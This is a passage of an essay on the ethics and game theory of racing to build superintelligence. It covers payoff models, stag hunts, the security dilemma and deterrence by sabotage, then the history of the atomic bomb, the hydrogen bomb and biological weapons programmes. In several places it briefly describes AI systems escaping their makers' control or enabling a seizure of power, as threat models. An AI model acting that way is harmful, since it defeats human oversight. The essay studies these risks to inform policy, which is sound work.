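Most of the time, though, nobody knows whether there will be a replacement. Suppose that a chemist's work would lead to 1,000 deaths, and there is a 95% chance that someone equally good would take the job. Refusing then prevents 50 deaths on average, and hardly any salary could outweigh that, so by Kagan's reasoning the chemist is wrong to accept. Nefsky can say that refusing might help, and neither Williams nor Parfit would excuse the chemist because a replacement might turn up. The people who disagree about George can mostly agree about this chemist. Yet people use the slogan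 most often in this situation, because "someone else will" sounds better than "someone else probably would". If the replacement might not turn up but would do more harm, the verdict depends on the numbers, as it did in the model of a developer and its rival.

### An emergency that has to end

A leader might admit that an act is ordinarily wrong but argue that extraordinary circumstances permit it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known account of this argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), borrowing the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill. He thinks a country may break even the rule against killing civilians if it faces an imminent and horrifying danger that it cannot prevent any other way.

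Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. For about two years after the fall of France in 1940, a Nazi victory looked quite possible, and bombing was almost the only way Britain could strike Germany. Walzer thinks deliberate attacks on civilians may have been justifiable then. By mid-1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany, so the justification no longer held, but the bombing continued, and most of the civilians it killed died after that date. Walzer adds that the attacks were wrong even while they were necessary, and that leaders who order such attacks must accept the guilt.

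The race plea has the same structure. In Bessent's version, the horrifying danger is a Chinese lead in AI, though he would still have to show that it is imminent and that there is no other way to counter it. A company has a weaker case, because Walzer allows political communities to do things in an emergency that he would not allow individuals to do to save themselves. A company therefore can't justify its actions by saying it would otherwise go out of business. It would have to argue on its country's behalf, and then the country should decide whether there is an emergency.

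Walzer's treatment of nuclear weapons suggests that the plea might be valid even if those who make it never say what would end the emergency. He thought it wrong to threaten to destroy cities, but he accepted the threat as a way of preventing nuclear war, and wrote that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". He therefore does not require an end date, but he does require a country that relies on the threat to be ready to give it up as soon as it can find another way to keep the peace. The comparison also makes the race plea look stronger than it is, because a country can spend decades threatening to use its missiles without firing one, while a developer that builds dangerous AI is already running the risk.

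Anthropic's June statement about a verified pause passes this part of Walzer's test because it names a condition that somebody could check. Bessent's plea also passes if he would drop it once China halted. A government fails this part if it cites its lead as a reason to continue and would also cite the loss of that lead as a reason to continue. British leaders in 1942 could see from a map that they were no longer fighting alone, but this government could make no similar discovery that its emergency was over.

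## Whether racing is rational when all would prefer to stop

Two governments could both want an emergency to end and still keep racing, because neither wants to stop while the other continues. People often call this a prisoner's dilemma, as Martin called the contest between AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects any treaty to be unstable, because a country that fell months behind might never catch up, and each side would be tempted to break the treaty first.

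If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, the United States is better off racing no matter what China does. If it is some other game, racing could be a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own country.

### How danger changes the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, assigns payoffs to the possible outcomes for two countries choosing whether to race to superintelligence. If nobody builds it, each country gets 0. Winning with a system under control is worth 1, and losing to a rival who controls its system is worth −1. If the winner loses control, everyone gets −9. When both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's system matters.

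Suppose first that the winner has a 5% chance of losing control. A country that races alone can then expect

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

Working out the other cases in the same way gives this table, with the American score first in each cell:

| Danger 5% | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **US races** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −0.45, when each could have had 0 if both stopped.

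Now raise the danger to 20% and change nothing else:

| Danger 20% | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **US races** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

If China stops, the United States now does better by stopping too, because even guaranteed victory isn't worth a 20% chance of catastrophe. If China races, the United States still does better by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who may each be tempted to chase a hare.

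With these scores, the game changes when the danger passes 10%. The threshold would be 1% if catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two were equal. The post quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who thinks mutual restraint could work only if the danger were "well north of 50%". That would be right for someone who thinks human extinction is no worse than victory is good. Some people may come close to that view. One commenter points out that superintelligence could let an ageing leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying, which is Bostrom's argument applied to one person.

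Evidence of danger can turn a race that no country should leave into a stag hunt, where the best result is for both to stop. The evidence doesn't end the race by itself, because both countries racing is also a stable result. A country should stop only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The confidence it needs falls as the danger rises. The United States would need to think China at least 44% likely to stop if the danger is 20%, 26% if it is 30%, and 11% if it is 50%.

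The post's author notes that how bad it is to lose doesn't change which game the countries are playing, but does change how much they have to trust each other. If losing scored −3 instead of −1, the United States would need to be 62% confident that China would keep a pause, at a danger of 20%. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a good reason to insist on verification, but not a reason to refuse a pause that China is certain to keep.

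Economists at the research organisation RAND reached a similar result with a more general model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare a normal pace of development with an accelerated one that neglects safety. Let A be the value of being first, B the value of being second, x the chance that a country going at the normal pace beats one that accelerates, and c the cost to both countries of the extra danger. Mutual restraint is stable if

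(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. This gain is small if accelerating barely improves the country's odds of coming first, or if coming second is nearly as good.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's acceleration imposes the whole cost c on both. Under this assumption, once China has accelerated, the United States adds no danger by joining in, so it always should. The assumption is questionable if both countries will build the technology and either system could escape. The LessWrong author concedes in a comment that if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, then above some level of danger each country should stop regardless of what the other does. A government that expects several systems to exist side by side therefore can't assume that it should race because its rival is racing.

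The fact that companies and governments are racing doesn't show which game they are in, since they may have misjudged it. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A neighbour's effort is no evidence of what is inside, because the neighbour doesn't know either.

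### When the rival's choice depends on ours

The case for racing in a prisoner's dilemma is a dominance argument, so it has the same weakness as the argument against calling a doctor. It works only if the American choice has no effect on what China does. If China would copy whatever the United States did, then at a danger of 5% the United States would be choosing between both countries stopping, worth 0, and both racing, worth −0.45.

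Stopping can be the better choice even if China is not a perfect copy of the United States. If China would certainly race when the United States raced, stopping is better as long as there is more than a 68% chance that China would stop when the United States stopped.

Whether racing is rational depends partly on whether one side's choice influences the other's or merely resembles it. Two governments that reason alike may tend to choose alike even if neither can see what the other is doing. David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that it is rational not to cooperate even with someone who thinks just as you do, because your choice is only evidence of theirs and can't change it. Other decision theorists disagree. Governments and AI companies can mostly avoid this dispute, because they watch each other closely and can respond.

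In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose again in every round until one of them develops the technology. Each country can then hold back, knowing that if either accelerates, the other will accelerate permanently. This threat works best while the technology is likely to be many rounds away. If the technology will probably arrive in the next round, a country that accelerates has little to fear from later retaliation. Countries that rely on this threat to maintain restraint should therefore try to establish that restraint early.

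Even if all would prefer to stop, one has to stop first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia about two firms whose work steadily raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Each firm may be rational or the kind that never stops. A rational firm stops when it learns that its rival has stopped, so the firm that stops first is betting that its rival is rational and will find out in time. If the firms trust each other very little, they race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.

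Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. It makes stopping first more rewarding, because a rational rival follows sooner, but it also reduces the loss from waiting for the rival to stop first. Clark reports that at moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first eliminate the chance of an early stop, and restores it only when detection becomes very fast. This is a problem for plans that improve monitoring gradually. It is also a reason for both sides to stop on an agreed date, though they would still need to detect cheating quickly.

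In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that cooperation can be rational even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. He compared opportunists, who always do whatever benefits them most at the moment of choosing, with conditional cooperators, who cooperate with anyone who seems disposed to cooperate too and otherwise look after themselves. If people can judge each other's characters well enough, conditional cooperators will find partners and opportunists mostly won't. Someone choosing which kind of person to be would therefore choose to be a conditional cooperator. Gauthier concluded that it is also rational to act like one, even when cheating would bring a greater benefit.

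Critics usually object to that last step. Suppose the danger is 5% and China has stopped because the United States has a reputation for cooperating. The United States no longer needs that reputation, and it would get 0 by keeping its word and 0.5 by racing. In Parfit's example, a man faced with an armed robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Gauthier would answer that if a disposition is the best one to have, acting on it is rational too. Philosophers still disagree about whether that follows.

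Gauthier's argument also works only if rivals can read each other's characters, which is difficult when governments change their leaders. This is one reason promises to stop are hard to believe. In a stag hunt, his argument is unnecessary, because each side does best by keeping its promise if the other has stopped and will stay stopped.

### Cutting corners to win

Countries and companies can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up to win.

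Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

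The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by being more reckless.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε gains about ε/μ in its chance of winning, and each such gain is worth s × e, the difference between its own safe success and a rival's. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the two are equal, so

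s = μ / (n × e),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster their formulas give when μ is 2:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
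| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, disaster is likelier with more teams and more enmity between them, although extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. More surprisingly, disaster is also likelier when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is fairly rare. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second-best team divided by the enmity, so even two strong teams will take very large risks if they are closely matched. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

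That result is uncomfortable for an industry whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart and publish their benchmark scores. But it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption for a race between two states. In its model, a higher score only makes victory more likely, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. With a lead of 0.1, a state has about a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5, and an 88% chance when it is 20.

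In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer. A state that can see it is too far behind to catch up stops taking risks, and two evenly matched states gain little by cutting corners because luck will decide most of the outcome. Knowing no state's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

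Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's history, when nobody is sure what will work, and to rise as developers get closer to the goal. If so, publishing progress becomes more dangerous over time. That is a reason to let inspectors check safety and compliance without making public exactly how close each company is. The reason is strongest for recursive self-improvement, where people may think a small lead will decide the outcome.

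They also consider what happens if the loser's system can cause a disaster too. The danger rises because each state's caution now protects it from only part of the risk, which gives it less reason to be cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, a wider gap between rivals raises the danger if they are bitter enemies and lowers it if they aren't, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary. Trying to pull far ahead of China could therefore increase the danger if it also made relations much worse.

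None of the teams or states in these models thinks a disaster is worse than a hated rival's victory. The two outcomes are equally bad at an enmity of 1, which is the maximum. A government that thought extinction was nine times worse than defeat would cut far fewer corners.

### The security dilemma

The race itself can also create enmity. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe. The others arm in response, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Two states that want only to be left alone can frighten each other into an arms race. The September exchange between American officials and the Global Times was somewhat like this, since each side quoted the other as its reason for continuing.

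Jervis argues that how bad the dilemma is depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. When attack is easier and the weapons look alike, even peaceful states have good reason to fear each other. A state can protect itself without alarming anyone when defence is easier and the weapons look different.

AI does badly on the second test, because the same model can find software flaws for people who want to repair them or people who want to break in. Nobody knows yet how it will do on the first. But governments can influence both. They could give defenders early access to new models and confine very large training runs to registered sites, so that a secret attempt at superintelligence would look different from ordinary business. Jervis also finds that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being exploited. A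 country with well-defended computer systems would lose less if it misjudged its rival, so defensive work may help bring about a pause as much as diplomacy does.

### Racing to defeat oneself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants Aschenbrenner's main assumptions that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear power, that governments know this, and that they care above all about survival. It then gives three reasons why a government with these beliefs should be afraid of its own race.

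The first danger of racing is war, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the work is finished. Secrecy won't solve the problem, because such a large project is hard to hide. If the rival's spies can steal the results, the leader will lose its lead. Otherwise, the rival has more reason to attack.

A system that could defeat every army would be deadly to its own makers if it escaped their control. An advantage that large would probably come from very sudden progress, which makes losing control more likely, as Astral Codex Ten also argued.

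Finally, even a system under control would let the few people in charge of it overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect verification could be enough.

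This result depends mostly on the 10, which they chose for illustration. Another of their examples gives the opposite result. The United States thinks its superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. It should therefore build, and would change its mind only if the chance of escape rose above 20%. The example leaves out war and coups, so a supporter of the race has to argue that those risks are small. The threat to democracy may also not deter the decision-makers. A president who expected to control the system might find concentrated power attractive, which the model leaves out because it treats a country as a single person.

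Still, the argument creates a problem for Aschenbrenner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. If the prize is as great as he says, China has strong reason to try to stop the United States from winning it. If it is much smaller, the United States can accept coming second. The race argument is strongest if the prize is in between, large enough to be worth great risks but not so large that a rival would fight to keep the other side from winning it.

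### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could keep the peace, because a state that expects its rivals to disable its project won't try to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and present it as a situation that may soon exist between the great powers, not as advice to attack anyone.

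If the danger is 5%, a country that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.5. Suppose successful sabotage would reduce that payoff to −1, the same as losing the race. Racing alone is then worse than stopping if sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of success, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government has to trust the other, or even believe that AI could escape control. Trump could keep calling that danger a hoax and still be deterred by the risk that China would sabotage American data centres.

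*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. Both conditions are doubtful. Destroying a building doesn't destroy an idea that has cut the number of chips a project needs. It is also hard to know when to strike. A nuclear missile launch is obvious, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and rivals could disagree for months about whether a company had reached the point that would justify an attack. A state that waits too long loses its chance, so it may be tempted to attack on weak evidence.

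The attacks could start with hacking and corrupting models, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, allow that carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing, but put more hope in cooperation. Sabotage works best as a backup to an agreement that defines what is forbidden and allows inspections. Without such an agreement, strikes meant to prevent a race could cause the war that Katzke and Futerman fear.

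### What winning is worth

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence could give its owner something close to total victory, as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the value of winning vary. In their model, a safe win is worth 1 to a state and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if W is 0.3, the loser gets 0.7. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and the harm from catastrophe can be many times the value of winning.

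For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds. Each is the cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, above which a state should pause:

| Winner's advantage | Role of luck | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Larger | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Small | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | Small | Any cost | 2.0 |

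In the harshest race, where the winner takes everything and a small edge counts for a lot, a joint pause between evenly matched states is stable even if a catastrophe is only 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, each state should pause even if the other doesn't. If one state is ahead and has an 88% chance of winning when both are equally careful, it will be willing to pause if the other does, but the laggard will want to race unless a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard may therefore need a share of the benefits before it agrees to pause.

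The model behind these results makes assumptions that favor a pause. States that pause still build superintelligence, only more slowly and with no risk, and one of them still wins. Few safety researchers would promise that much. If a pause removed only part of the danger, the thresholds would be higher.

Whether a government races also depends more on how dangerous it believes AI is than on how dangerous AI actually is. Roussel and colleagues argue that officials are taking the danger more seriously, and cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A government that thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero will see a prisoner's dilemma where its own scientists see a stag hunt, and it will race as long as it disbelieves them.

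## What rivals did in past weapons programmes

Governments can misjudge their rivals as badly as they misjudge the danger. Historians can check what governments believed about their rivals' older weapons programmes, because defectors and archives have since revealed what the rivals were doing. Nobody can yet check whether Washington and Beijing are right about each other's AI plans. The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and then a hydrogen bomb because it feared a Soviet one. In 1969 it gave up biological weapons, although it knew little about what the Soviet Union had.

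### The German bomb

Physicists had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb when the war began in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, convinced himself that only the ability to retaliate would stop the Germans from using such a bomb. He wrote in a 1985 article, quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), that he never imagined the Allies would use their own bomb, even against Germany. In early 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory.

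By then the Manhattan Project had been the only serious competitor in the race for about two years. In 1942, the year the American army took charge of the project, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. German scientists kept trying to build a small reactor, but it never worked. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Roosevelt had acted out of a "false fear" of what Hitler might be doing.

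The Allies learned only at the end of 1944 that Germany had no large bomb project, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and gathered evidence of this. According to another article in The New York Review of Books, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, presumably told the head of the British team, James Chadwick, who told Rotblat. Rotblat had already begun to think the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first, because it was taking the Americans so long. In a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he had stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Once he heard that they had given up, he resigned, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. In *Retrospective*, his obituary of Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that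 the Germans would fail.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, and he wondered why they didn't leave too. *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the 1985 article, lists the reasons they gave him. The most common was scientific curiosity. Those who gave it wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to work against its further use once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat says these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

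The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, and no discovery about Germany could have removed it. Curiosity and career interests were different. They had presumably been there all along, behind the fear of Germany, and were enough to keep people working when that fear had gone. Those who put off the debate delayed it until the bomb existed. Before the test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so people did consider some evidence about danger, but the project didn't slow down when its original purpose disappeared. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the test took place in July.

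Groves may never have shared that purpose. Rotblat remembered him saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat wrote this 41 years later and didn't vouch for the exact words. But Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy, and that he had run the project on that basis. If he did, news about Germany could not have changed his decision. A leader who names one rival in public may have another in mind, or may want the weapon regardless of who the rival is.

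Secrecy also limited the effect of the news. When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Rotblat said instead that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, so his colleagues never heard him argue that the project had lost its justification. Some may not have known what Alsos had found. The small number of departures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that scientists were indifferent to the news.

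### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The next rival, the Soviet Union, did build an atomic bomb, and first tested one in August 1949. Several American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". Nobody yet knew how to make this bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion in a form of hydrogen and might be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing bombs.

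The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to make an unqualified commitment never to build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on how the Soviet government responded to a proposal that both countries renounce it. Although their position was conditional, Fermi and Rabi used harsher language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

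In response to the race argument, the majority accepted that the Soviets might succeed, but said that an American programme would not deter them from trying. They also said that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb, and they hoped that American restraint would set an example. The same report recommended developing more atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the majority did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

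Three of the five commissioners agreed with the advisers. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, their memorandum to President Truman, Lilienthal (1949) and his fellow commissioners accepted that the Soviets could probably build the weapon about as quickly as the Americans. They also believed that the United States could detect the first Soviet test, and that hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area it could destroy by 1956. Henry Smyth, one of the three, pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed.

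Two weeks later, Strauss (1949) argued more strongly for building the weapon. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he wrote that a Soviet effort might already be "well along to completion", that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds, and that if the United States renounced the weapon, the Soviets might easily be the only ones to have it. He also doubted that the Kremlin would believe the renunciation. The chemist Harold Urey was unhappy about the bomb but still thought that America should not "intentionally lose the armaments race" (Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

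Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, at a seven-minute meeting. According to Bundy, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everyone nodded, he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." He didn't read the supporting analysis. Nor did he ask whether the Soviets would hold back if the United States did, or how much the United States would lose by waiting to see. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, but no representative of either government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

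### What waiting would have cost

The officials who assumed that the Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb were right. A Soviet group had been studying one design since 1946, and in June 1948 a second group, which included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, joined the work, according to Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*. Strauss was wrong to fear that they might be nearly finished. The main tests came in this order:

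| Date | Country | What it tested | Explosive power in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first full hydrogen device, which weighed some 80 tons | 10 |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large atomic bomb | 0.5 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | The "layer cake", which an aircraft could carry and which got about a fifth of its energy from fusion | 0.4 |
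| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a full hydrogen bomb readily adaptable for aircraft | 15 |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first full Soviet hydrogen bomb, set to half its predicted power | 1.6 |

A full hydrogen bomb here means a design that engineers could enlarge almost without limit. The dates and sizes of the Soviet tests come from *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017).

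*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) uses this record to ask what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice of Oppenheimer's committee. Herbert York, who wrote it, had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up to compete with Los Alamos in designing hydrogen bombs. York assumes that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, and in his worst plausible case they test on the same dates as they actually did. The United States detects the August 1953 explosion, learns from the fallout that it was partly thermonuclear, and starts its own crash programme. The Americans actually took about 33 months to get from Truman's decision to the Mike test. The same interval counted from August 1953 puts the first American hydrogen bomb test in the spring of 1956, about five months after the Soviet one.

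York thinks the Americans would probably have been quicker than that, perhaps succeeding by September 1955, because they would have had better computers and the results of smaller fusion experiments that the committee had supported. A few months either way would hardly have mattered, since it takes years to get from a first test to a large stockpile. By later estimates, the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had little more than a hundred. The Americans also had King, which was slightly more powerful than the layer cake.

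York thinks it more likely that American restraint would have delayed the full Soviet bomb until 1957, 1958 or later. Mike had shown the Soviets that a much better design existed, and York suspects that its fallout gave them clues to how it worked. Hirsch and Mathews supported him in a 1990 article, carried by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). They found that the British had learned the key to the design by analysing debris from the 1955 Soviet test, so the Soviets could have learned it from Mike. But Soviet documents released since then contain no sign that they did. Wellerstein and Geist report that even after building their own bomb, Soviet scientists weren't sure whether the American ones worked on the same principle. The Soviets seem to have reached it by trying to compress the layer cake with a separate atomic bomb.

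If so, American restraint would have slowed the Soviets less than York hoped. His worst case survives, because it assumes no delay at all.

### The reply to York

Gorelik thinks that Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the bomb, judged the situation better than his colleagues did. Gorelik quotes Sakharov, who wrote in 1989 that Stalin and his police chief Beria would never have given up the weapon. According to Sakharov, they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have continued either way. Sakharov was writing forty years later, and in 1949 he was a young designer, not one of Stalin's advisers. But he knew the Soviet programme from the inside and by 1989 had no wish to flatter its leaders.

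Sakharov's testimony is strong evidence against the hope that the United States could have led by example. It weakens York's argument much less, because York had already assumed that the Soviets would continue. To refute York, one would have to show that a delay of a few months would have harmed the United States, and Sakharov didn't address that in his remarks.

Bundy replies that York is persuasive about the technology but not about the politics, because no president could have escaped terrible political damage if he had held back and the Soviets had then seemed to break through. This explains Truman's decision well but is weaker as a justification, since it rests partly on how voters would have reacted to a setback that York thinks would have done little military harm. A fairer defence of Truman is that he couldn't know in 1950 that the Soviets would need almost six more years.

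Truman had an option that needed less foresight. Bundy argues that the United States could have proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which would have left both sides free to continue their theoretical work. Nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and the ban would have needed no inspectors because the Americans could detect a large test from outside Soviet territory, as they had in 1949. Fermi and Rabi had suggested nearly the same thing in their annex. If Stalin had refused, or had signed and then tested, the United States would have known and could have started its own programme with roughly the delay York describes. Stalin might well have refused, and Bundy doesn't claim otherwise, but he objects that nobody put the idea to Truman.

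Bundy blames this partly on secrecy. The debate involved so few people that George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, was advising on the hydrogen bomb without knowing how many atomic bombs his country had, so he couldn't have worked out what it would lose by waiting. The Soviet test of 1949 did influence Truman's decision, but nobody gave Truman the evidence that might have shown it was safe to wait.

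### The germ weapons that one side gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, such as vaccines. A few months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He didn't wait for a treaty or ask the Soviets to do the same first.

American officials believed that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but had little firm information about it. They based their decision mainly on what they knew about the weapons themselves. A government review, the first thorough one in many years, found that the weapons' effects were hard to predict and that the United States didn't need them to deter an attack, because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued that it was foolish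 for a rich nuclear power to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon spoke of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Evidence about the weapons' danger and usefulness led the government to stop during the Cold War, without any assurance about its rival.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

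The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the fullest account and draws on interviews with people who worked in the programme. Alongside its military laboratories, the government set up a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of them tried to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no detailed account from inside until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the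 military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

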